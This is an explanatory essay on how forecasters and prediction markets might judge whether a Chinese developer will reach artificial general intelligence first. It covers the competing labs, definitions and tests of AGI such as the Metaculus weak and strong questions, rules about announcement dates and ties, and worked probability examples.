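# Will China Be First to Artificial General Intelligence? How Forecasters Judge the Question

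## The question and the contenders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Forecasters, who assign probabilities to future events and track their own accuracy, are interested in who will succeed first. One version of their question is how likely the Chinese government, or a developer linked to China, is to reach AGI before anyone else.

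The question is hard to judge partly because it is unclear what would count as reaching AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the common definition of AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. That definition doesn't specify how many tasks, or which humans. CNAS also allows that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case it would have no particular arrival date. The competitors are also hard to compare. Developers train and test their strongest models in private, and a government programme might publish nothing. Outsiders can compare the products on sale, but the result may depend on systems that only their makers have seen.

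### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a written rule for deciding the answer. People respond with a probability, such as 10%. Once the outcome is clear, an administrator applies the rule and records the answer, a step forecasters call resolution. Each participant then receives a score, which is better the more probability they gave to what happened. A single score is little evidence of skill, because a person who gave 10% to an event that then happened may have misjudged it, or may have been right that such events happen one time in ten. Skill can be seen only across many questions, and there will be only one first AGI, so readers have to judge a forecast about it by its reasoning and by the forecaster's record on other questions.

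Metaculus is a website that collects probability forecasts from thousands of people and scores their accuracy. For each question it publishes a community forecast, which is the median of users' probabilities, with recent forecasts counting for more. Individual errors tend to cancel out in a median unless, as Metaculus notes, the whole group leans the same way. That may well happen with Chinese AI. Forecasters on an English-language site presumably read much the same English-language coverage of Chinese laboratories, which few of them have visited. If that coverage underrates or overrates the laboratories, taking the median will not correct the error.

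Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* compares a prediction market to a stock market, except that the shares are in beliefs about future events. A share might pay one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of ten cents means that traders together put the chance at about 10%. More confident traders can buy more shares, which gives them more influence than they would have on a median. One drawback for distant events is that a buyer's money sits idle until the question resolves, which can take decades. For example, Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which is closely related to the China question and has American companies in the lead, stays open until the end of 2075.

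A question's written rules, or resolution criteria, define the event being forecast. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* includes a useful check from the political scientist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant, looking into the future, say definitively whether the criteria had been met? "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, and the suggested substitutes include whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. "Will China be first to AGI?" also fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which test of AGI to apply, whether a secret success counts, and what makes a developer Chinese. Leaving these decisions to the person who resolves the question is impractical too, since Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than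 about fifteen minutes to settle.

Small differences in wording can change what a question measures. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2025) resolved No. The answer depended on a lab's claim, so a false claim could have made it Yes, while a lab that had AGI and kept it secret would have left it at No. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a play-money market on Manifold, pays out on whoever has made the most progress if no system qualifies by 2030. A trader who thinks AGI is thirty years away can therefore sensibly buy shares in today's leader. The market's prices combine beliefs about who will build AGI with beliefs about who will be ahead at the end of 2029, and an observer cannot separate the two.

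Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear and Annulled when an assumption behind it has proved false, and in both cases nobody receives a score. Forecasters therefore have a reason to consider only the futures in which the answer will be clear, which leaves out most of those in which a secret state programme reaches AGI first.

### The developers in late 2026

The frontier is the group of most capable AI models at a given date, and the public frontier is the part of it that outsiders can use. American companies hold the public frontier at the end of 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI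 has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

Neither of the two leading models is AGI yet by an employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave them and four other models real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

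*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as AI companies. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI, which now appears in rankings as SpaceXAI, are also close enough to be contenders. Rankings change within weeks. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third place in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models.

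The Chinese field is wider, and its members have odder origins. Kimi comes from Moonshot, a Beijing start-up. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, and its R1 model upset stock markets around the world in January 2025. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. The e-commerce company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Seed models and the video generator Seedance. Gul counts dozens of others, including Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The food-delivery company Meituan entered only in June 2026, with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

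Gul argues that having this many companies is a strength, because China stays in contention if one or two fail, and any of the others could produce a surprise. The forecast depends on the best Chinese developer at the time, whichever it is, so each extra company does raise China's chance a little. It probably raises it by less than a simple count would suggest, because the companies face the same shortage of advanced chips and learn from one another's publications, so if one falls short, the others are likely to as well. Gul also expects different Chinese companies to overtake their American rivals in different skills, as ByteDance has done in video, but AGI as usually defined requires one system to have all the skills.

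State-backed institutes are harder to assess. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research organisation, dates the first local AGI initiatives, in Beijing and other parts of the country, to 2020. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a state-driven plan that pursues several routes to general AI at once, some of them modelled on the brain. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and underlie Claude, GPT and Kimi, are only one of those routes. CSET worries that Western companies rely so heavily on this technology that they could not quickly switch to another if it stalled. The institutes therefore matter most if language models stop short of AGI. Language models have shown little sign of stalling so far, and no state institute appears among the leaders of the public rankings.

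Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) and run the model on their own machines. The leading American developers mostly sell access and keep their weights private. The division is not exact, since Amazon publishes an open-weight model, Ergo, and a Chinese developer may sell a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Open weights help forecasters because anyone can test what the model does.

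Lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures it by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. By this method, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind on 3 December. A gap in time is easier to interpret than one in test points, because ten points mean little unless one knows how fast the leader is gaining them. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The lag between laboratories, on which the forecast depends, can therefore differ from the lag between their public models.

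Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and do experiments. Analysts measure it in operations or in chips. Governments can restrict compute more easily than ideas, and the United States and its allies do so through export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives how Chinese laboratories cope with the shortage. They work on algorithmic progress, which means improving methods to get the same capability from less compute, such as by using only part of a model for each fragment of text. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan considers distillation a serious matter but does not believe that it fully explains the quality of the Chinese models.

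### When AGI comes, who leads in AI, and who ought to win

Whether China will be first to AGI is a different question from when AGI will arrive, and two people can disagree by decades about the date and still give China the same chance. The date still matters, because a later one gives a follower more time to catch up. On Metaculus, which has separate questions about the date, one community forecast for the first general AI system centred on November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would draw level with the frontier in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported the remark in *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026). By its founder's own estimate, ByteDance will be too late if AGI arrives in 2028, but it may have had years at the frontier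 if AGI arrives in 2036.

Leading in AI as a whole is different from reaching AGI first. Chan, who doubts that AGI is the goal of Chinese policymakers at all, sees China's industry competing in other areas, including efficient models, adoption, robots and self-sufficiency in chips. It is doing well in some of these. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Yet Chan judges that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered.

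Success in the other races only partly helps a country win that one. Free downloads bring in little money for research, while closed American models earn far more. Robots may not count at all, because the rules of *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* exclude physical labour. A country could therefore build most of the world's humanoids without getting closer to winning.

Which country ought to win is a question of values and policy, and much of the writing about the race is advice to one side. Chan was telling Congress how America could stay ahead. CNAS recommends, among other things, that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Any forecaster can use the facts in such work, but an author who wants more spending or tighter controls has some reason to make the race sound close. It is also uncertain how much the winner would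 gain. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail.

Preferences can also enter through the forecast itself. If a high published probability of a Chinese win led Washington to tighten export controls, that win might become less likely. Metaculus tries to keep questions with this kind of harmful feedback off its platform, but it concedes that the risk is hard to assess.

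## What would count as AGI

The choice of a test for AGI affects when it arrives and can also affect who is likely to get there first. American companies lead on the exams and programming problems that developers usually set for language models, so a test made up of such tasks favours American companies. A test that also requires a robot to build something might favour a Chinese developer.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, shows how much forecasts can depend on wording. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The study explains that full automation also depends on the economy putting the machines to use. But the survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues,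 told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. The two events are therefore nearly the same, and much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the phrasing. Sarma and colleagues also note that even when people share a definition, have similar training and look at the same data, they often differ widely about timelines.

### Metaculus's weak AGI question

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the date of AGI. The easier one is number 3479, from January 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of a single system that could do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person. The system has to:

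- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text with a hidden person and a hidden program and try to tell them apart;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, where each question turns on what a word like "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
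- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that he credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, its GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and its GPT-4 with the SAT. A strict judge could dispute all three results.

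The Turing test result comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who in 2025 had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. But Metaculus's administrators read the Loebner criterion as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, who would probably do better than the study's students and paid volunteers did in five minutes. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019.

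GPT-3 is a weak candidate for the Winograd item, since OpenAI reported in 2020 that it scored about 78% on Winogrande. Today's models would almost certainly pass 90%, but developers have largely stopped publishing the score because a test that every leading model passes no longer helps to compare them. On the SAT, OpenAI reported a mathematics score of 700 out of 800 for GPT-4, and 600 would have been enough in 2016. However, the SAT item also limits training data. Practice exams are all over the web, and outsiders cannot check how many of them a model was trained on, so a strict judge could reject every frontier model on this ground.

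The *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement is still unmet. The game gives almost no points until the player has climbed ladders, jumped over a skull and fetched a key, so a program that learns from its score has little to learn from. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that two specialised exploration programs reach all 24 rooms of the first level in about 60% of runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 or 43 million frames. The 100 hours allowed is 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames per second, so even these programs need about twice the limit. They also could not take an SAT or hold a conversation.

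General models have the opposite weakness. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4o worked out that it had to fetch the key but could not carry out the moves, and it scored zero. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the much newer Astra learned unfamiliar games and finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person. Those games are turn-based, though, while *Montezuma's Revenge* needs well-timed jumps. A current model might well manage it, but no developer appears to have published an attempt, so the weak AGI question may stay open until someone publishes a successful one.

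### Metaculus's strong AGI question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a higher bar in August 2020 with question 5121. This also requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask hard questions and unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robot hardware;
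- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to virology;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

One good demonstration is enough for the Turing test or the car assembly. The system must also be integrated enough to explain its exam answers and report its progress while assembling the car, which prevents a developer from simply combining four separate programs. A direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developer, or a vote by a small expert committee can settle the question.

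The MMLU condition has become easier. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies an older version of the Metaculus criteria, which required a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the 90% average. Aryo Gema and colleagues found in 2024 that 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked had errors, so a system that answered every virology question correctly might still have failed the older condition. Leading models have met the current condition since 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored about 92%.

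The programming condition is probably within reach too, but it is hard to be sure because developers now use longer, more realistic programming tasks and rarely run APPS. If enough of the benchmark's answer-checking tests are faulty, even a perfect programmer might not reach 90%.

Nobody appears to have held the two-hour Turing test with a frontier model, and products like ChatGPT and Claude would do badly in one. Their developers train them to acknowledge that they are AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could identify them by asking how to make a chemical weapon and recognising the style of the refusal. A developer would have to prepare a special version to impersonate a human for two hours, and would earn little from it. The model car condition is also unmet, and is the only one of the four that requires a skill most language model companies do not sell.

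The strong AGI question may still be too easy. Each of its tasks takes hours at most, so a system could pass and still be unable to do a job for a month. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the passing system being too limited to count as AGI. The market is tiny, and its author decides the outcome by judging whether any fundamental limitation keeps the system from tasks such as running a company or developing new medicines. The strong AGI question could also be too hard. An AI that had taken over most office work would not pass if it could not use a screwdriver, or if its developer never let it pretend to be human.

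### Tests based on work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", wording that was still on the company's website in June 2026. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but require only that the system work at or above human level.

OpenAI may already consider the charter's test passed. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Franzen (2026) connected the remark to the charter in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. But Brockman did not present any measurement of economically valuable work. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual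 concept", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Hong found that even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which counts against Brockman's claim. If Brockman is right, an American company has already reached AGI first and there is nothing left to forecast.

AGI can also be defined by profit, which is easier to measure than work. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main early investor, reportedly once agreed to treat AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. According to Willison (2026), a later version of their contract required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. That requirement was still in force in February 2026 and ended with a new agreement in April. A profit test would be hard to fake, but the result depends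 on commercial success as well as ability. A Chinese company could build the most capable system in the world and still fail the test because it gave the weights away.

Another possible test is automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do a large share of the work of building better AI systems. OpenAI expects this to determine the pace of progress within the next few years, so it may well be the event that matters most. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research as a signal to revise forecasts, though not as a definition of AGI. Only the laboratories can see how much they have automated, and they might not count it the same way. If a researcher approves an AI's experiments every morning, a laboratory could count that as doing the research or as supervising it, and the percentage would change a great deal depending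 on the choice.

### Tests based on mental abilities

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. The lowest level of performance, Emerging, is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, Expert means the 90th percentile, Virtuoso the 99th, and Superhuman better than everyone. A general system reaches its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The ability to control a robot would add to a system's generality but is not required.

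"Levels of AGI" rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging and judged the Competent level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Models have improved a lot since then, but the paper did not specify a list of tasks, so people can still disagree about which level a model of late 2026 has reached.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, is more exact. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and it measures this with ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored just under 60%. Both got zero for storing long-term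 memories because they did not keep learning from experience as a person does. Under this definition, a developer with the best model at everything else could reach AGI later than one that solved memory first.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes tests of reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human does. That definition is very demanding if "any skill" includes plumbing and surgery. The organisation's ARC-AGI-3 test, which consists of abstract games on a screen, covers only a small part of it.

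### One case with different winners

Suppose that in 2029 an American company has the world's best model for desk work, meaning anything people do at a computer, but the model cannot control a robot. A Chinese company's system is slightly weaker at desk work, though still better than most professionals, and it can also guide robot arms through an assembly job by following printed instructions. The American company has led at desk work all along, so if both systems pass a test that covers only desk work, the American one will have passed first.

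| Test | Physical work in the test | First in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI question (3479) | None, but a fast video game | American, unless the game is the last obstacle |
| Strong AGI question (5121) | Assembling a model car | Chinese |
| OpenAI's charter | As much as the economy contains | American if desk work is "most" work, otherwise probably neither |
| $100 billion in profits | None required | Whichever company earns more, probably the American one |
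| Automated AI research | Almost none | American |
| Google DeepMind's levels | None required | American, at any level both have reached |
| Hendrycks's ten abilities | None | American, if both systems have long-term memory |
| ARC Prize's definition | Any skill a human can learn | Neither |

The Chinese system wins outright only on the strong AGI question. It also has a chance on the weak one, because developers who train AI to move robot arms presumably work on timing and control, which GPT-4o lacked in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

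The result under OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the economy is desk work. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Measured by wages, a model that beat people at all desk jobs would fall just short of "most" work. Many other jobs include some desk work, such as a nurse's record-keeping, and counting it might take the American model past half. The Chinese system's skill at assembly would add only a little, so it would have the advantage only if the total were very close to 50%. The charter also does not specify which economy to use, and poorer countries have fewer desk jobs than the United States.

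China's strength in making robots does not by itself make the Chinese system in this example likely. The strong AGI question lets the AI use any suitable hardware and tests only how well the AI controls it, and an American developer can buy Chinese robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, for example, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models for Anthropic on several robot bodies, including a four-legged Go2 from the Chinese company Unitree. Chinese developers may still benefit from having more robots from which to collect training data.

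### The objection that there is no threshold

A critic could object to all of these tests by extending CNAS's point that AGI may not be a discrete event. AI systems acquire different abilities at different times, and by the time they match people at the last one, they will have been far better at others for years. If no moment in this process is the arrival of AGI, then "first to AGI" does not refer to any event, and it makes no sense to give it a probability. Some developers have begun to describe AI progress in similar terms. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles refers to "each successive level of AI capability", and Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" on the day he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

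The usual reply is that a forecasting question needs only a stated test. The first system to meet the four conditions of the strong AGI question, if any ever does, will settle that question whether or not the system deserves the name AGI.

This reply does give the question a meaning, but the forecast is then only about the test, and an AI could pass the test without much else following. ARC Prize designed its series of tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could use OpenAI's own system for keeping its earlier reasoning, and 62.7% when it had to rely on its written notes. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a top score would not be proof of AGI. For people who care about military power, jobs or the speed of further progress, a forecast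 of who will pass a test is useful only to the extent that the test tracks those things. Some of the people forecasting on Metaculus may also be answering with their own idea of AGI in mind instead of the model Ferrari.

The objection matters little when one developer is far ahead in everything, because that developer would pass every test first, but it matters more when the lead is short. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the weak and strong AGI questions to resolve nearly six years apart, many times the lag Raschka measured. That leaves plenty of time for another country to take the lead, so the first country to pass the weak test might not be the first to pass the strong one.

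A forecaster who has to give a single probability for "China first to AGI", when the question doesn't specify a test, can estimate a probability for each kind of test and weight it by how well that test fits the meaning of AGI. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives China a 5% chance on tests of desk work and a 25% chance on tests that include robots, and weights them 80% and 20%. The combined probability is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9%. With equal weights it would be 15%. Two people who agree about every laboratory in both countries could therefore publish quite different forecasts because they weight the tests differently.

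## What would count as first

Forecasters who agree on a test for AGI must also agree on when a developer has passed it. One laboratory may have a capable system for months before anyone outside hears of it, while a rival releases its system within a week of getting it to work. Which of them is first depends on whether the rules use the date the system first worked or the date it became public.

### Four dates

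The rules could use the date on which:

- a system that could pass the test exists inside a laboratory;
- its developer announces it;
- people outside the company can test it;
- a judge, such as a Metaculus administrator or a committee of experts, accepts that it has passed.

These dates can be far apart. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Astra only to trusted partners. Within days, the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026), the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. OpenAI's best system therefore existed before outsiders could test it.

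Even the developer may be unsure when it first reached AGI. OpenAI's Brockman said the company would cross most people's threshold for AGI with its previous model, with Astra or with the next one, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reported in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*.

Suppose that two companies build AGI in 2031, on this invented timeline:

| Event | American company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
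| System exists | 10 January | 5 March |
| Developer announces it | 20 June | 2 May |
| Outsiders begin testing | 1 September | 2 May |
| Judge accepts the result | 15 October | 20 November |

The American company spends months on safety checks. The Chinese company publishes its model's weights on the day of the announcement, but the first outside testers get conflicting results, and the judge asks for a second round of tests. The American company is first to have the system and to win the judge's acceptance, while the Chinese company is first to announce and to let outsiders test.

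The American company's delay is realistic. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported in *OpenAI承认：为了AGI安全，推迟最新模型，赚钱也得让路* that OpenAI held back its newest model for safety reasons. If American companies keep their strongest models private for longer than Chinese companies do, China has a better chance of being first under a rule that uses the date a system becomes public than under one that uses the date it first exists.

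The date of acceptance is the least informative of the four because it depends on how quickly the judge works. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) labels Metaculus questions by the day Metaculus recorded an outcome, and notes that the event may have come earlier. Rules that require the date of the pass avoid this problem, since a judge could then rule in November that a system passed in May.

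### What existing questions measure

In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme, opened question 1705, *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved*. To count, a declaration had to be made by 31 July 2026, and the official making it had to claim AGI for their own country and use the term itself. "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would have counted from an American minister or agency but not from a French one. The claim did not have to be true. Under the rules, forecasters were to consider governments' political incentives as well as technical progress.

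No government appears to have made such a declaration by the deadline, so the answer was presumably No. The programme has since closed, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive has scores for 298 of its 409 questions.

If question 1705 asked which country would be first to declare that it had AGI, the answer would depend mostly on how willing officials are to boast. The question would also need a rule about translation, because the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is a much weaker claim.

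In Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the winner must achieve AGI and be the first to reveal it through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. If AI researchers widely agree that AGI has been achieved, their agreement overrides the market's own test.

For joint work, the market's rules give the win to whoever leads the research, even if somebody else pays for it, so Anthropic could still win after a takeover by Meta. If no partner leads, the win goes to the one higher on the market's list of options, which has OpenAI at the top, then Google, with governments and universities at the bottom. An equal partnership between Alibaba and Google would therefore count as a win for Google. No Chinese developer has its own option. DeepSeek would count as "another specific company", and a Chinese state laboratory would share an option with the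 American government, so the market's prices cannot show China's chance of being first.

The rules of Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* do not match its title. The market resolves YES if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030 and NO if neither does. The announcement can come from a government, a major research organisation or an established technology company, and it counts even if it is later disputed. The price in one copy of this tiny market was 60%, which estimates the chance that either country will announce AGI in time. The price would be the same whether traders gave China a 1% chance of announcing first and America 59%, or the reverse.

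Other titles are also misleading, though less so. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a market listed in a cryptocurrency wallet, pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, whether or not it has achieved it. Metaculus asks when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The date is when all three have happened, so a secret system would not count.

### Ties, disputed claims and secret systems

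Manifold's China-or-US market treats announcements on the same day as simultaneous, but it does not specify a time zone. When it is 8 a.m. on 2 May in Beijing, it is 5 p.m. on 1 May in San Francisco. A tie can also arise because the evidence is too vague to show which of two systems came first. If the question is whether China reaches AGI before anyone else, a tie should count as No.

Disputed claims are more likely than ties, and some have already been made. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra. KFBK News Radio's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the claim. AGI Society pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman, whose remark came a few days earlier, gave a definition or a test.

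Strict rules about wording can exclude remarks like these. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires a company to announce officially that it has achieved AGI, and "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough. Huang was speaking about another company's model and Brockman was giving a personal view, so neither remark should count. Strict wording doesn't prevent a false announcement, however.

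Relying on news reports brings a different problem, because they may disagree. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* describes a market on the betting site Polymarket that draws on several sources and has no rule for choosing between them. If newspapers disagreed over whether a remark like Brockman's was an announcement, traders could not know in advance which side would be paid.

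A secret system may come to light long after the question has closed. Something similar happened with RSA, an encryption method that became a standard on the internet. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented it in 1977. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out essentially the same method in 1973, but the agency did not reveal this until 1997. A judge deciding in 1978 who was first would have wrongly named the three researchers, with no way of knowing about Cocks's work.

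Rules can keep a question open in case of such a discovery, but then nobody receives a score for decades. They can instead set a cut-off and accept that the answer may be wrong. With a cut-off, a forecaster who expects a secret Chinese programme to win should give China a lower probability than they really believe, because the judge may never see the evidence.

### If AGI never arrives

If no system has passed the test by the deadline, nobody has come first. Depending on the rules, the question might then resolve No or be annulled, and forecasters should give different probabilities in the two cases.

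Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some system will pass by the end of 2035. If one does, the forecaster gives a Chinese developer a 15% chance of having been first. That 15% is a conditional probability, because it applies only if AGI arrives in time. The chance that AGI arrives in time *and* a Chinese developer is first is a joint probability. With a vertical bar standing for "given", the calculation is:

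P(AGI by 2035 and China first) = P(AGI by 2035) × P(China first | AGI by 2035) = 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09

The forecaster should therefore answer 9% if the question resolves No without AGI, and 15% if it is annulled.

A joint probability alone reveals little about how a forecaster rates China. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2035, and China a 10% chance of being first if it does, gets a joint probability of 9%. Someone who puts both chances at 30% also gets 9%, but rates China's chance of being first three times as high.

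The two numbers can move in opposite directions. If an American breakthrough raised the chance of AGI by 2035 from 60% to 90% and lowered China's conditional chance of being first from 15% to 12%, the joint probability would rise from 9% to 10.8%, even though China's position in the race had worsened.

The choice of year also affects the conditional probability. Suppose the original forecaster puts a further 30% chance on AGI first arriving between 2036 and 2050, and gives China a 25% chance of being first in that case because it would have had longer to catch up. The joint probability for 2050 is 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 16.5%. Dividing by the 90% chance of AGI by 2050 gives a conditional probability of about 18%, compared with 15% for 2035.

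Manifold's "first to reveal" market adds a third possibility, because it still pays out on the leader if AGI has not arrived by the deadline. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in time, and that a certain company has a 10% chance of winning if it does and a 5% chance of being judged the leader if it does not. A fair price for that company is then 6%, with 2 points from the case where AGI arrives (0.20 × 10%) and 4 points from the case where it does not (0.80 × 5%).

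### Reasons to claim, to hide and to avoid the word

Under any rule that relies on announcements, the result also depends on who wants to make one. Huang had a commercial reason, since Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train AI. His post pointed to the Nvidia hardware behind Astra, Kanchwala reports in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Developers can also use a claim to attract investors, customers and staff.

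OpenAI once had a contractual reason as well. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI and Microsoft by disputing it, which is presumably why they later agreed to have experts verify any declaration. A new agreement, announced in April (OpenAI, 2026), lets Microsoft keep a licence until 2032 and receive payments until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Brockman's remark in September therefore put neither the licence nor the payments at risk.

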